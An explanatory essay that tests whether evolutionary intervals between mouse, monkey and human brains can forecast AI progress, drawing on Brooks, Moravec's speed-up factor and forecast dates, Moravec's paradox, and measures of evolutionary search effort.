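# Do the evolutionary gaps between mouse, monkey and human predict the pace of AI?

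## The animals, the dates and the inference

Some people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) use the timing of evolution as a guide. Animals with brains roughly like a mouse's appeared many tens of millions of years before monkeys. The human line took only six or seven million years to get from an ape-like ancestor to people who write and build computers. These forecasters use the animals as waypoints, meaning levels of ability that mark how far AI has come. They treat the time between two waypoints in evolution, the evolutionary interval, as a measure of how hard it is to build AI that gets from one to the next.

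The idea is old by the standards of the field. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1984), in *Robots That Rove*, set evolution's "leisurely 100 million years between significant changes" against machines that make similar strides in decades, and Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, argued from the same timetable a few years later. Laid out in steps, the inference runs like this:

1. Evolution took a long time to get from one waypoint to the next, and much longer over some stretches than over others.
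2. A stretch that took evolution a long time was a hard problem, and a stretch that it crossed quickly was an easier one.
3. What was hard for evolution is hard for engineers too, so AI will be slow over the same stretches and fast over the others.

If all of this holds, AI's traversal times (the calendar time between one waypoint and the next) should rank in the same order as the evolutionary intervals. On the boldest version of the inference, they should also be in the same proportions.

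Only the claim about evolution's timetable can be looked up. Inferring that a step was hard because it took a long time requires an argument about what evolution was doing during that time. Biologists already dispute a related argument, the "hard-steps" model, which holds that human-like intelligence is so improbable that it would never evolve on most planets. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) finds the basis for this view uncertain. Extending the inference from evolution to engineering requires a further argument, since engineers can copy, skip ahead and buy more computers.

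The inference looks quite natural for one way of building AI, which is to rerun evolution inside a computer. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) considers which organism such a simulation should start from. A simple organism is easier to encode but leaves more computation to do before anything human-like appears. A complex organism shortens the run, but the programmer has to decide which of its many properties matter and how to encode them. In such a simulation, the remaining evolutionary time is something like a measure of the computation still to do. The companies behind today's leading AI systems don't build them this way, so the inference needs some other justification in their case.

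### Dates and neuron counts

The last common ancestor of two living species is the most recent species from which both descend. Researchers estimate when it lived by counting genetic differences between living species and calibrating the rate of change against fossils. *Ancient evolutionary origins of epigenetic regulation associated with posttraumatic stress disorder*, a genetics paper, gives a consistent set of dates for the branches on the way to humans. It puts the split from chimpanzees at 7.2 million years ago, from macaques at about 25, from mice and rats at 83.3 and from the platypus at 217.8. The platypus split is the earliest among living mammals, so it can stand in for the first mammals. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014) use slightly older dates in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, around 90 million years ago for the split between the rodent and primate lines and about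 230 million for the ancestor of all mammals. There is only a rough figure for the first nervous systems. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, a 2023 paper, credits the abilities that all animals share to "over 500 million years of evolution".

The neuron counts come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counts the nuclei. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) explains that she counts neurons instead of weighing brains because a rodent brain and a primate brain of the same weight hold very different numbers of neurons. The mouse, macaque and human figures below are from *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011). Nobody had counted a chimpanzee's neurons, and the figure from her chapter in *In the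 Light of Evolution* (2013) is a prediction based on the rule that relates brain size to neuron number in other primates.

| Waypoint or reference date | Last common ancestor with humans, million years ago | Neurons in the living animal's brain |
|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems (reference) | more than 500 | – |
| First mammals (reference) | about 220–230 | – |
| Mouse | about 83–90 | 71 million |
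| Macaque | about 25–30 | 6.4 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 6–7 | about 28 billion (predicted) |
| Human | – | 86 billion |

The chimpanzee date of 7.2 million years is reasonably well supported. *Phylogenetic analyses of complete mitochondrial genome sequences* (2007) gives fairly close dates of 5.7 million years from proteins and 6.4 million from DNA.

The mouse date is shakier. *Comparative genomics reveals putative evidence for high-elevation adaptation in the American pika*, from 2022, gives 87.7 million years, close to the usual figure. But *Geologically calibrated mammalian tree and its correlation with global events*, from 2023, uses about 64 million years for the group that contains both rodents and primates, which would put their split just after the mass extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs. The analysis used that figure as a calibration, so it is closer to an assumption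 than to an independent measurement. The later date shortens the interval between the mouse and macaque splits from about 60 million years to under 40 million, which is still about twice as long as the next interval.

Estimates of neuron counts also vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, repeats the average of 86 billion for the whole human brain but lists three studies of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, whose averages range from about 10 billion to 21 billion neurons. A factor of two is tolerable here because the human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse brain.

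### A living mouse is not an ancestor

The two columns of numbers in the table describe different animals. The neuron counts come from living mice and macaques, while the dates refer to extinct ancestors that those animals shared with humans. Humans did not descend from mice; the two lines have been evolving separately for the same length of time, and researchers only presume that their common ancestor resembled a mouse.

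The presumption is reasonable for brain anatomy. Early mammals had small, smooth brains. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues compared 41 living species from six groups of mammals, looking for features shared by distant groups because those were probably inherited. They concluded that the ancestral brain had much the same cellular make-up as the brains of today's rodents and afrotherians, the group that includes elephants. It is much harder to work out what early mammals could learn or remember.

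For more recent species, fossil skulls give evidence of brain size. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* uses braincase volume to estimate that *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus*, extinct relatives of humans that lived after the split from chimpanzees, had 27 to 35 billion neurons. It predicts 28 billion for the living chimpanzee. The common ancestor therefore plausibly had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, though both numbers come from the same scaling rule, so neither does much to confirm the other.

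Split dates also don't show when animals first reached each level of ability, which matters more for the forecast because an evolutionary interval should run from one such time to the next. If mammals already had mouse-like brains 220 million years ago, then mouse-level ability is more than twice as old as the split between mice and humans. The date for monkeys depends on which monkey one picks. *Phylogenetic analyses of complete mitochondrial genome sequences* puts the split between Old World monkeys (such as macaques) and New World monkeys (such as capuchins and marmosets) at 37 to 38 million years ago. Since there are monkeys on both sides of that split, their common ancestor was presumably already some kind of monkey, about 7 to 13 million years before the macaque date in the table.

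Depending on these choices, the time from mouse-like to monkey-like animals could be anything from roughly 25 million years (from 64 to 38 million years ago) to roughly 180 million (from 220 to 38 million years ago). "Tens of millions of years" is a fair summary of the split dates, but a calculation that uses this interval starts with an uncertainty of about a factor of seven, even before it makes any assumptions about AI.

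### Shrinking intervals and two ways to read them

The intervals get shorter towards the present, whichever dates one uses. In the genetics paper's dating, about 280 million years passed between the first nervous systems and the first mammals, then 135 million until the mouse split, 58 million until the macaque split, 18 million until the chimpanzee split and 7 million until the present. Each interval is roughly a third to a half as long as the one before it.

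Some of that neatness comes from the choice of animals. Anyone who lines up species by how closely they are related to humans will get dates that cluster towards the present. Adding the orangutan (18 million years) or leaving out the macaque would give a different series. Still, most of the time passed before the mouse and human lines split. About 83 percent of the 500 million years since the first nervous systems had gone by at that point, about 95 percent when the macaque line split off, and more than 98 percent when the chimpanzee line did.

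One possible inference from this timeline is that AI will spend a very long time below human level. Paul Werbos, a pioneer of methods for training neural networks, wrote in *From ADP to the Brain* (2014) that "Nature itself did not learn to build a mouse overnight". He thought researchers would be lucky to build a machine with the full learning ability of a mouse within a century. He allowed 20 to 25 years or more, at the pace of research at the time, for the most basic level of his roadmap alone.

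Another reader looks at the same history and concludes that once AI gets near an animal's level, human level is close. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a conversation from September 2025, that someone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. Humans were animals before they had language, he argued, and language is a thin layer on top. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *Critique of Pure Learning*, a set of lecture slides, makes mouse-level AI the goal for a similar reason: what animals do is the hard part, and reasoning is the easy part. Werbos himself had supplied some anatomy for this view. In *Using Adaptive Dynamic Programming to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*, from 2006, he estimated that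 99 percent of the higher parts of the human brain consist of structures that the smallest mouse also has. (He added that understanding the mouse would certainly not be the whole job.)

These two readings are compatible. The timetable, if it predicts anything, predicts slow progress to the level of a mouse and then fast progress to the level of a human. The practical disagreement is about whether AI has passed the mouse yet, because most of the 500 million years still lies ahead if it hasn't, and very little is left if it has.

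"Mouse-level" covers several abilities. A mouse finds its way around, recognises food and danger, controls its body and keeps learning all its life, and a machine could match some of these abilities but not others. Werbos complained about companies that had announced the equivalent of a cat brain when their hardware simulated as many neurons as a cat has but had none of the cat's ability to cope with everyday life. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* sets a far stricter standard, the "embodied Turing test", which requires an artificial animal to deal with the physical world about as skilfully as the real one.

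AI systems need not gain abilities in the order that animals evolved them. Patel pointed out to Sutton that the AI systems of 2025 could solve difficult mathematics problems, which almost no animal can do, yet lacked the continual learning that every mammal has. Ranking living animals is also dubious. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a review from March 2026, rejects the idea that large-brained primates are "more evolved" or uniformly "more intelligent" than other mammals. The animal names can still serve as rough markers if one specifies which ability is being compared.

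### Why the pace below human level might matter

How fast AI gets from mouse-level to monkey-level ability matters mainly because it may bear on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The speed of takeoff refers to how long that period lasts. A discontinuity is a jump in ability well above what earlier progress would lead one to expect. A two-year takeoff could be fast without involving a discontinuity if AI had been advancing through the lower levels at the same rate for years. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running an AI system. It comes up constantly in this debate because people can estimate it, very roughly, for brains as well as for machines.

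AI's progress below human level is the natural place to look for evidence about takeoff, because it comes first. If AI gets from mouse to monkey to human level in a few years, and human level is just the point that evolution happens to have reached, then the same pace would take AI well past humans in a few more years. Slow progress through the animal levels would suggest a slow takeoff and more time to prepare.

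The weak point is the assumption that nothing changes at human level. Progress might slow once AI systems that learn from human writing have absorbed what people know, or speed up once AI systems can do AI research. The shrinking intervals also allow a more alarming interpretation. If a few million years of changes to an ape's brain were enough to produce human civilisation, perhaps small improvements near the human level make a large difference to what AI can do, and a steady pace through the animal levels would give little warning of the jump.

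## Two ways of turning evolutionary time into a forecast

Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec both treated evolution's timetable as a guide to building intelligent machines. Brooks used it to rank the parts of intelligence from hard to easy and gave no dates. Moravec divided each evolutionary interval by a fixed speed-up factor to predict how long machines would take to make the same progress. He also published dates for robots as capable as lizards, mice, monkeys and humans, and some of those dates have passed.

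### Brooks: what took longest is hardest

Brooks wrote *Intelligence without Representation* in 1987 and published it in a journal in 1991. Most AI researchers at the time wrote programs that reasoned with symbols, and left others to connect the symbols to cameras and motors. Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought they had picked the easy part of the problem, and he cited a chronology of life on Earth as evidence.

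In his account, single-celled organisms appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and photosynthetic plants about a billion years later. The first fish arrived about 550 million years ago, reptiles 370 million, mammals 250 million and primates 120 million. The immediate predecessors of the great apes came 18 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million. Farming and writing belong to the last 20,000 years, and expert knowledge to the last few hundred. (Some of these dates have aged badly. Primates can't be 120 million years old if their line split from the rodents' 83 to 90 million years ago. But corrections of this size make little difference to his argument.)

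Brooks concluded that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are all "pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". That essence, for him, was the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He inferred that this was the hard part because evolution had spent most of its time on it.

On Brooks's dates, 84 percent of the history of life had passed before the first fish appeared, and 99.93 percent before the first humans. If building human-level AI took a century, and each stage took the same share of that century as it did of evolution, everything distinctively human would be built in the last 26 days. Brooks did not make this calculation, and his argument depends only on ranking the stages by difficulty, but that ranking also assumes that the time evolution took reflects difficulty.

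He concluded from this that engineers should build simple but complete artificial animals, get them working in the real world, and then add abilities in roughly the order that evolution did. His laboratory built insect-like robots that wandered around offices without any central model of the world. One of them, Herbert, collected empty soda cans.

In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) had already argued from evolution that mobile robots were the way to intelligence, without relying on how long evolution took. He compared separate branches of the animal kingdom. Plants and animals that stay in one place have neither imaging eyes nor complex nervous systems. Most molluscs are slow, nearly blind shellfish, but octopuses and squid, molluscs that took to swimming, have good eyes and large brains. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates was a worm-like creature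 with a few neurons, so large brains must have evolved separately on the two branches. Moravec counted birds as a third case.

This is better evidence than a single timeline because it includes several independent cases. It suggests that moving about favours the evolution of intelligence, but it doesn't show that a machine has to move before it can reason, the claim Brooks's building plan depended on.

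### AI learned to talk before it could tidy a kitchen

Brooks was wrong about the order of construction. The first AI systems to converse fluently were language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and have no body. They went on to do research-level mathematics while robots were still struggling with housework. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni had already argued that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a foundation for AI research. He suggested that researchers could study complete agents in software environments such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper.

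Some robots now get their reasoning from an existing model, so the body comes last. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connects a general vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to a humanoid robot with a library of ready-made motor skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. The model decides which skill to use next, and a memory of earlier camera views helps it keep track of things it can no longer see. In a kitchen it had not been trained on, the robot threw away spoiled milk cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view.

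Brooks concluded that reasoning was simple *once* a creature could sense and act, but language models skipped that stage. A defender of Brooks could reply that they didn't really skip it, because they learn from text written by people with bodies, who had already put their experience of the physical world into words. That may well be part of why language models work. But it doesn't justify the construction plan, because engineers were able to use the results of half a billion years of sensing and moving without repeating any of it.

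His ranking of difficulty has done better. In September 2026, after years of fluent chatbots, *General-purpose home robots face sensing test* (Liao, 2026) described the market for such robots as still at an early stage, with reliability in cluttered, changing homes as the main obstacle. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) treats doing the laundry as the real test. Handling everyday objects is an old skill in evolutionary terms, and engineers have found it hard to reproduce.

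Vision fits a ranking by evolutionary age less well. Computers became good at recognising objects in photographs in the early 2010s, about a decade before chatbots became fluent. Brooks's premise implies the opposite order. Animals have had eyes for about as long as they have had brains, so seeing should be among the hardest abilities to reproduce and should have come long after language. The ranking does correctly place manipulation after language.

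### Moravec's paradox

Brooks's ranking is better known as Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easy to make computers do things people find hard, such as mathematics and logic, and hard to make them do things people find easy, such as seeing and walking. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at perception and mobility. Like Brooks, he explained this by saying that people have inherited a huge stock of unconscious skill from their animal ancestors, and that reasoning is only "the thinnest veneer of human thought".

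In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) estimated that ordinary computers of the time were about a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow reasoning such as chess, and about a million times worse at perceiving and moving. Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked, had produced desk-sized machines that played chess at grandmaster level, but the only robots that could pick up the chess pieces were complex and unreliable.

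Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, later compared human abilities to a landscape that rising water slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about 50 years. It has since risen well past theorem proving, as he expected. It has also covered much of social interaction, at least the part people can do by typing, but not hand-eye coordination.

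Communication is another exception to the explanation by age alone. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that basic communication between animals is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He proposes that a skill will be hard to reproduce if it is old *and* if being better at it made a large difference to survival and reproduction, so that natural selection kept improving it. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication, he argues, meets only the first, because there is little advantage in being good at it when every other member of the species is bad at it. The reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees is too recent for natural selection to have improved it much.

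Erdil also suggests a way to spot heavily optimised skills without knowing their history. Almost everyone is about equally good at them, whereas the best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as typical ones. He therefore expected AI to take over mathematical research, software engineering and novel writing before plumbing, car repair and surgery. The first half of that list has gone largely as he expected. That prediction was fairly safe by December 2024, when language models could already write code, but it would have been harder to make from Brooks's version of the argument, because he thought reasoning had to come after bodily skills.

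Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that there is any regularity to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he notes that nobody has tested the paradox by sampling tasks and plotting how hard each one is for people against how hard it is for AI. Researchers ignore thousands of tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and also tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks will show a strong negative relationship whether or not one exists across all tasks.

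This seems right as a criticism of the general rule. One of Moravec's favourite examples shows how much depends on the choice of task. He told IT World Canada that it was much harder for a computer to vacuum a rug than to prove theorems. But in 2002 iRobot began selling the Roomba, a cheap vacuum cleaner that moved around the floor more or less at random, and research-level theorem proving took another two decades. Vacuuming a rug is easy if a crude method will do, but hard if the task includes moving the chairs and picking up the socks.

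Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill built on top of the old ones. He says the early programs that impressed Moravec worked only in closed worlds with complete rules, while open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which is supposedly on the hard side of the paradox. In January 2026 he still counted scientific research among the unsolved cases. AI's results in mathematics have since weakened that example, though mathematics is the most favorable case for AI because a computer can check a proof. These points make the age of an ability weak evidence about when AI will get it, but they don't refute the narrower claim that Brooks and Moravec shared, that skilled handling of objects is much harder to build than it looks.

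### Moravec's speed-up factor

To get dates, Moravec needed a way to compare brains with computers. He based it on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it well and his own robots performed a similar task. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he calculated that the retina checks about a million small patches of the image for an edge or a movement about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections per second. An efficient robot-vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer needs about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), to do the retina's work.

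The processing layer of the retina weighs about 0.02 grams. If all nervous tissue computes as much per gram, one gram provides 50,000 MIPS, the figure Moravec used for a rat's brain. A 1,500-gram human brain would then provide 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million. He called the method "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges" in his December 2000 article *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*.

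Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by weight is risky, because the retina does one specialised job and a brain's weight is a poor guide to its number of neurons. Moravec's estimate for humans had been ten times lower in 1991. Still, 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, is at the low end of the range that Erdil estimates for the human brain from synapses and firing rates.

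Moravec thought chess supported the figure. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or one thirtieth of a human brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply one thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent estimate of that fraction, and one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the check could have caught only a very large error.

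Moravec's *Robots*, a slide talk from October 2000, states that the largest nervous systems had doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms around 550 million years ago. The processing power of robot controllers doubled every year or two. Fifteen million years is 7.5 million to 15 million times as long, so robots were developing about 10 million times as fast as brains had evolved.

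Moravec reached the same factor by another route in his December article, where he set the number of neurons in the largest brains beside the number of bits in the memory of large computers:

| Neurons or bits | Animals | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | Worm-like animals, 570 million years ago | 1940 |
| About 100,000 | First vertebrates, 470 million years ago | 1955 |
| A few million | Amphibians, 370 million years ago | 1965 |
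| Several billion | Early primates, under 65 million years ago | 1995 |
| About 100 billion | Humans | 2005 (expected) |

Evolution covered this range in 570 million years and computers in 65, which gives a factor of about 9 million. Moravec admitted that matching one neuron to one bit was arbitrary, but sliding one column against the other doesn't change the ratio of the speeds. (The list does imply a doubling of neurons every 20 million years or so, where the October talk had 15 million.)

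The third derivation uses elapsed time alone, and here Moravec stated the premise outright. In *Robots, After All* (2003), he estimated that evolution took about 200 million years to get from the first animals with nervous systems to animals with brains as capable as a guppy's, and that robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. "If we accept that evolutionary time roughly estimates engineering difficulty", he wrote, the remaining 350 million years would take robots about 35 years, which implies human-level robots in about 2038.

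The "20 years" is generous, because in the October 2000 talk he had compared the first computer-controlled robots, from 1970, to the first animals with nervous systems, and his robots of 2000 to guppies. Using that 30-year span lowers the speed-up factor to under 7 million and moves the forecast for human-level robots to about 2055.

A bigger difficulty is that robots hadn't developed at a steady rate. Moravec stressed that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because researchers used falling prices to buy more machines rather than more powerful ones. Power then rose to 1,000 MIPS in a decade. The doubling time is one year if measured over the 1990s, which gives a speed-up factor of 15 million, but four years if measured from 1960 to 2000, which gives a factor of under 4 million. Moravec had a good explanation for the standstill and good reason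 to think it was over, but the factor depends too much on the period chosen to be treated as a constant of engineering.

### Dividing the intervals by 10 million

With a factor of 10 million, the conversion is simple. The 58 million years between the mouse and macaque splits become about 6 years. The 18 million years from there to the chimpanzee split become a little under 2 years, and the last 7 million become about 8 months. An AI as capable as a mouse would be followed by one as capable as a human in a little over 8 years, and it would spend most of that time on the way to the monkey. (The uncertainty over the dates of the first mouse-like and monkey-like animals carries over, so 6 years could be anything from 2.5 to 18.)

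Moravec's computing figures give another answer. A human brain at 100 million MIPS needs 2,000 times as much power as a rat's brain at 50,000. That is 11 doublings, or 11 to 22 years at one or two years each. The same method works for the separate stages, using the figures he gave in 1999 for robots like a mouse (100,000 MIPS), a monkey (5 million) and a human (100 million):

| Stage | Evolutionary interval | Interval divided by 10 million | Increase in MIPS | Time at 1–2 years per doubling |
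|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse to monkey | 58 million years | 6 years | 50-fold | 6–11 years |
| Monkey to human | 25 million years | 2.5 years | 20-fold | 4–9 years |
| Mouse to human | 83 million years | 8 years | 1,000-fold | 10–20 years |

(His mouse has twice the computing power of his rat, although a real mouse's brain weighs only about a quarter as much. The figures for the robots seem to be round targets for each stage, and not results of the retina calculation.)

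The two methods disagree because brains didn't grow at the same rate in every lineage. At one doubling every 15 million years, 11 doublings should have taken 165 million years, but the human line split from the rodents only about 83 million years ago. If the ancestor at that split had a brain like a rat's, brains on the human line must have doubled about every 7.5 million years, twice as fast as Moravec's average.

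His average describes the largest nervous systems alive at each date, which for a long time did not belong to our ancestors. By his account, early mammals had at most several hundred million neurons, while the dinosaurs around them had several billion. Our ancestors' nervous systems started well below the maximum size and later caught up, so they grew faster than the maximum did.

That is a problem for using a single speed-up factor. If computing power doubles every one to two years, the figures in the table give a factor of 5 to 10 million between mouse and monkey but only 3 to 6 million between monkey and human, because brains were growing faster by then. A forecaster has to assume either that the time AI takes to cross each gap shrinks in proportion to the evolutionary intervals or that it follows the growth in brain size.

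Moravec based his forecast on brain size, even though he talked about evolutionary time. In 2003 he put his four generations of robots at 10,000, 300,000, 10 million and 300 million MIPS, each about 30 times the one before. Equal steps in computing power gave him equal steps in time, so he expected the last three generations in about 30, 40 and 50 years. If he had used the evolutionary intervals, monkey-level robots would have come about 6 years after mouse-level ones, and human-level robots only 2.5 years after that.

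### How the dates have fared

Moravec gave dates for his stages many times, and the dates sometimes differed. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), a later version of the 1999 article, also includes dates for them.

| Text | Lizard | Mouse | Monkey | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Universal Robot*, 1991 | 2000–2010 | 2010–2020 | 2020–2030 | 2030–2040 |
| *Rise of the Robots*, 1999 | 2010 | – | – | 2040 |
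| *Robots*, October 2000 | 2020 | about 2030 | after the mouse stage | by mid-century |
| *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, December 2000 | 2010 | – | – | – |
| *Robots, After All*, 2003 | 2020 | about 2033 | about 2043 | about 2053 |
| *Rise of the Robots*, 2008 version | 2010 | – | – | 2040 |

The lizard stage was forecast for 2010 in the 1999 article, 2020 in the October 2000 talk, and "perhaps by 2010" two months later. The 2008 version still had 2010. The computing power assigned to the lizard also rose, from 5,000 MIPS in 1999 to 10,000 in 2003 and 20,000 in 2008. The guppy's rose from 1,000 to 10,000 MIPS, while ordinary computers were getting faster at about the same rate.

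Moravec's hardware forecast did well. In 1998 he expected computers to reach the power of a human brain in the 2020s. Erdil judges the H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, to be roughly comparable to a brain in raw processing power. It costs far more than the $1,000 Moravec had in mind, but an error of a few years is small for a forecast spanning three decades.

By "lizard" Moravec meant a "universal robot", a person-sized machine that could run programs for almost any simple chore, such as dusting, delivering packages or taking out the rubbish. No such robot existed in 2010, and none was on sale in 2020. His own company, Seegrid, had sold its first dozen robots by late 2007, but they were warehouse tractors that followed routes a person had shown them. His forecast for a smaller machine was closer. In the October 2000 talk, he predicted that 2010 would bring a vacuum cleaner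 that could map a home, recharge itself and empty its own dust into a larger container. Robots of that kind were on sale by the late 2010s.

By 2026 universal robots were in trials and early services. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that a first batch of 100 household robots had entered testing, and that one of them fetched and heated a simple breakfast in a model apartment in under 8 minutes. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports that a San Francisco company was offering home cleaning by humanoids in October. *What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics, 2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter, but describes most humanoids as research machines, showpieces or early factory and warehouse workers. If this is the beginning of the lizard stage, it came about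 16 years after the earlier date and 6 years after the later one.

The mouse stage required a robot that adapts to its owner's home by trial and error. Moravec's example was a machine that keeps banging its elbow while making beef stroganoff and learns to use its other hand. Engineers use reward and punishment to train robots, much as he described, but mostly before the robots leave the laboratory. Household robots that keep learning this way are not yet an ordinary product, so the 1991 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was too early. The date in the 2003 forecast is still seven years away.

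His monkey-level robot would rehearse a task many times in a simulated world before trying it in the real one. Training in simulation became common in robotics within the period he gave in 1991, though again engineers usually set up the simulation in advance, whereas he imagined the robot building its own from the room in front of it.

Moravec reserved human-level ability, including abstract reasoning, for the fourth generation of robots, due between 2030 and the 2050s. AI without a body has already reached much of that level, and language models were doing plenty of abstract reasoning by the mid-2020s. Moravec had expected something like this. In 1991 he wrote that the conventional AI industry would perfect reasoning on its own while robots advanced through the animal levels, and that engineers would eventually combine the two. But he didn't expect reasoning to be ready while robots were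 still at the lizard level. The kitchen robot built by Huh and colleagues is an early example of combining them.

A single speed-up factor can't produce that order of events, because it changes the pace of the whole sequence but still puts the lizard before the mouse and the human last. Like Brooks's plan, a forecast that uses one assumes that AI goes through the stages in evolution's order. It also assumes that engineers are faster than evolution by the same factor at every stage.

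Moravec wrote in 1999 that if computing power was what mattered, robots would match each animal once their computers were fast enough. If he was wrong, "we will someday find specific animal or human skills that elude implementation" even on computers powerful enough to match the whole brain. By his estimate, desktop computers became fast enough to match a lizard in about 2008, when ordinary ones passed 10,000 MIPS and a few reached 50,000. General-purpose household robots took nearly two more decades to reach trials, and the one in the Stanford kitchen relies on a model that needs vastly more computing power than he allowed for a lizard. He may have underestimated the lizard's computing power by a factor of thousands, or the hardware may have been sufficient and nobody knew how to program or train it. Either way, the date at which a computer reaches an animal's MIPS rating is a poor guide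 to when a robot will have the animal's skills.

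## What the length of an interval measures

Moravec's speed-up factor treats every million years of evolution as the same amount of work. But a million years of mice contains far more births than a million years of apes, and a slightly better brain may improve survival much more in one lineage than in another. A fairer measure is search effort, the amount of trial and selection in an interval. It depends on population size, generation length and selection pressure as well as time.

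Even a perfect record of search effort could be misleading, because people can only study evolution on a planet where it produced people. If one of the steps was very improbable and Earth got lucky, the fossil record would still show that step taking a reasonable amount of time.

### Years, generations and individuals

Compare the human line over the last 6 million years with a lineage that stayed mouse-like for the whole 58 million years between the mouse and macaque splits. Nobody has good figures for ancient populations, so the generation lengths and population sizes here are assumptions, chosen to be round and roughly plausible. The human line gets 20 to 24 years per generation and 100,000 individuals alive at a time. The mouse-like lineage gets one generation a year and 10 million individuals. (That is probably stingy to the mice, which can breed when they are two months old.)

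| Measure | Mouse-like lineage | Human line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 58 million | 6 million | about 10 |
| Generations | 58 million | 250,000–300,000 | about 200 |
| Individuals | 580 trillion | 25–30 billion | about 20,000 |
| Neuron-years | 4 × 10²² | 3 × 10²² | about 1.4 |

A neuron-year is one neuron alive for one year. The last row uses 71 million neurons for the mouse and an average of 50 billion for the human line, a figure between the chimpanzee's predicted 28 billion and the modern human's 86 billion.

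The forecast depends heavily on which row is used. Suppose AI takes 6 years to get from mouse level to monkey level. If the time AI takes for each step is proportional to the years evolution took, the step from chimpanzee to human takes about 7 months. If it is proportional to generations, the step takes 11 days. For individuals it takes under 3 hours, and for neuron-years more than 4 years. The 7-month forecast uses the only one of these quantities that geologists can measure, but that doesn't make it better justified than the 3-hour forecast.

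In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the AI researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom give a reason for counting neurons rather than animals. They were considering evolutionary algorithms, which improve a design by random variation and selection. Most of the computation usually goes into testing each variant, and testing a brain means letting it develop, learn and act. A trial with an ape's brain therefore takes far more computation than a trial with a mouse's. But if the hard part is finding the right design, the number of designs tried matters more than the size of each one.

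The population figures matter as much as the choice of row. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of humans before agriculture at fewer than 10 million. If the human line had numbered 10 million throughout, it would have contained 100 times as many individuals as in the table. The mouse-like lineage would then have had only 200 times as many individuals as the human line, which would have had about 70 times as many neuron-years.

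A large population produces more mutations, but each useful one still takes generations to spread. A textbook approximation puts the time for a helpful mutation to spread through a whole population at 2 ln(2*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the number of breeding individuals and *s* is the reproductive advantage from one copy of the mutation. If the advantage is 1 percent and everyone in the example breeds, the mutation takes about 2,400 generations (54,000 years) to spread on the human line and about 3,400 generations (3,400 years) on the mouse-like one.

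So about 110 such mutations could spread one after another in the human line's 6 million years, compared with about 17,000 in the mouse-like lineage's 58 million years. Several mutations can spread at once in animals that reproduce sexually, so this limit applies only to chains in which each change builds on the one before. If the advantage is 0.1 percent, only 11 could spread in sequence on the human line. The strength of selection for better brains therefore matters about as much as its duration.

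### Selection for other things

Intelligence wasn't the goal of evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that only a small part of all selection on Earth favoured it. A lot of selection went into unrelated contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites, in which each side has to keep changing just to keep up with the other. More went into the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, which engineers can replace with electricity. Mutations that have always killed their carriers also keep recurring, a waste that a programmer could easily avoid.

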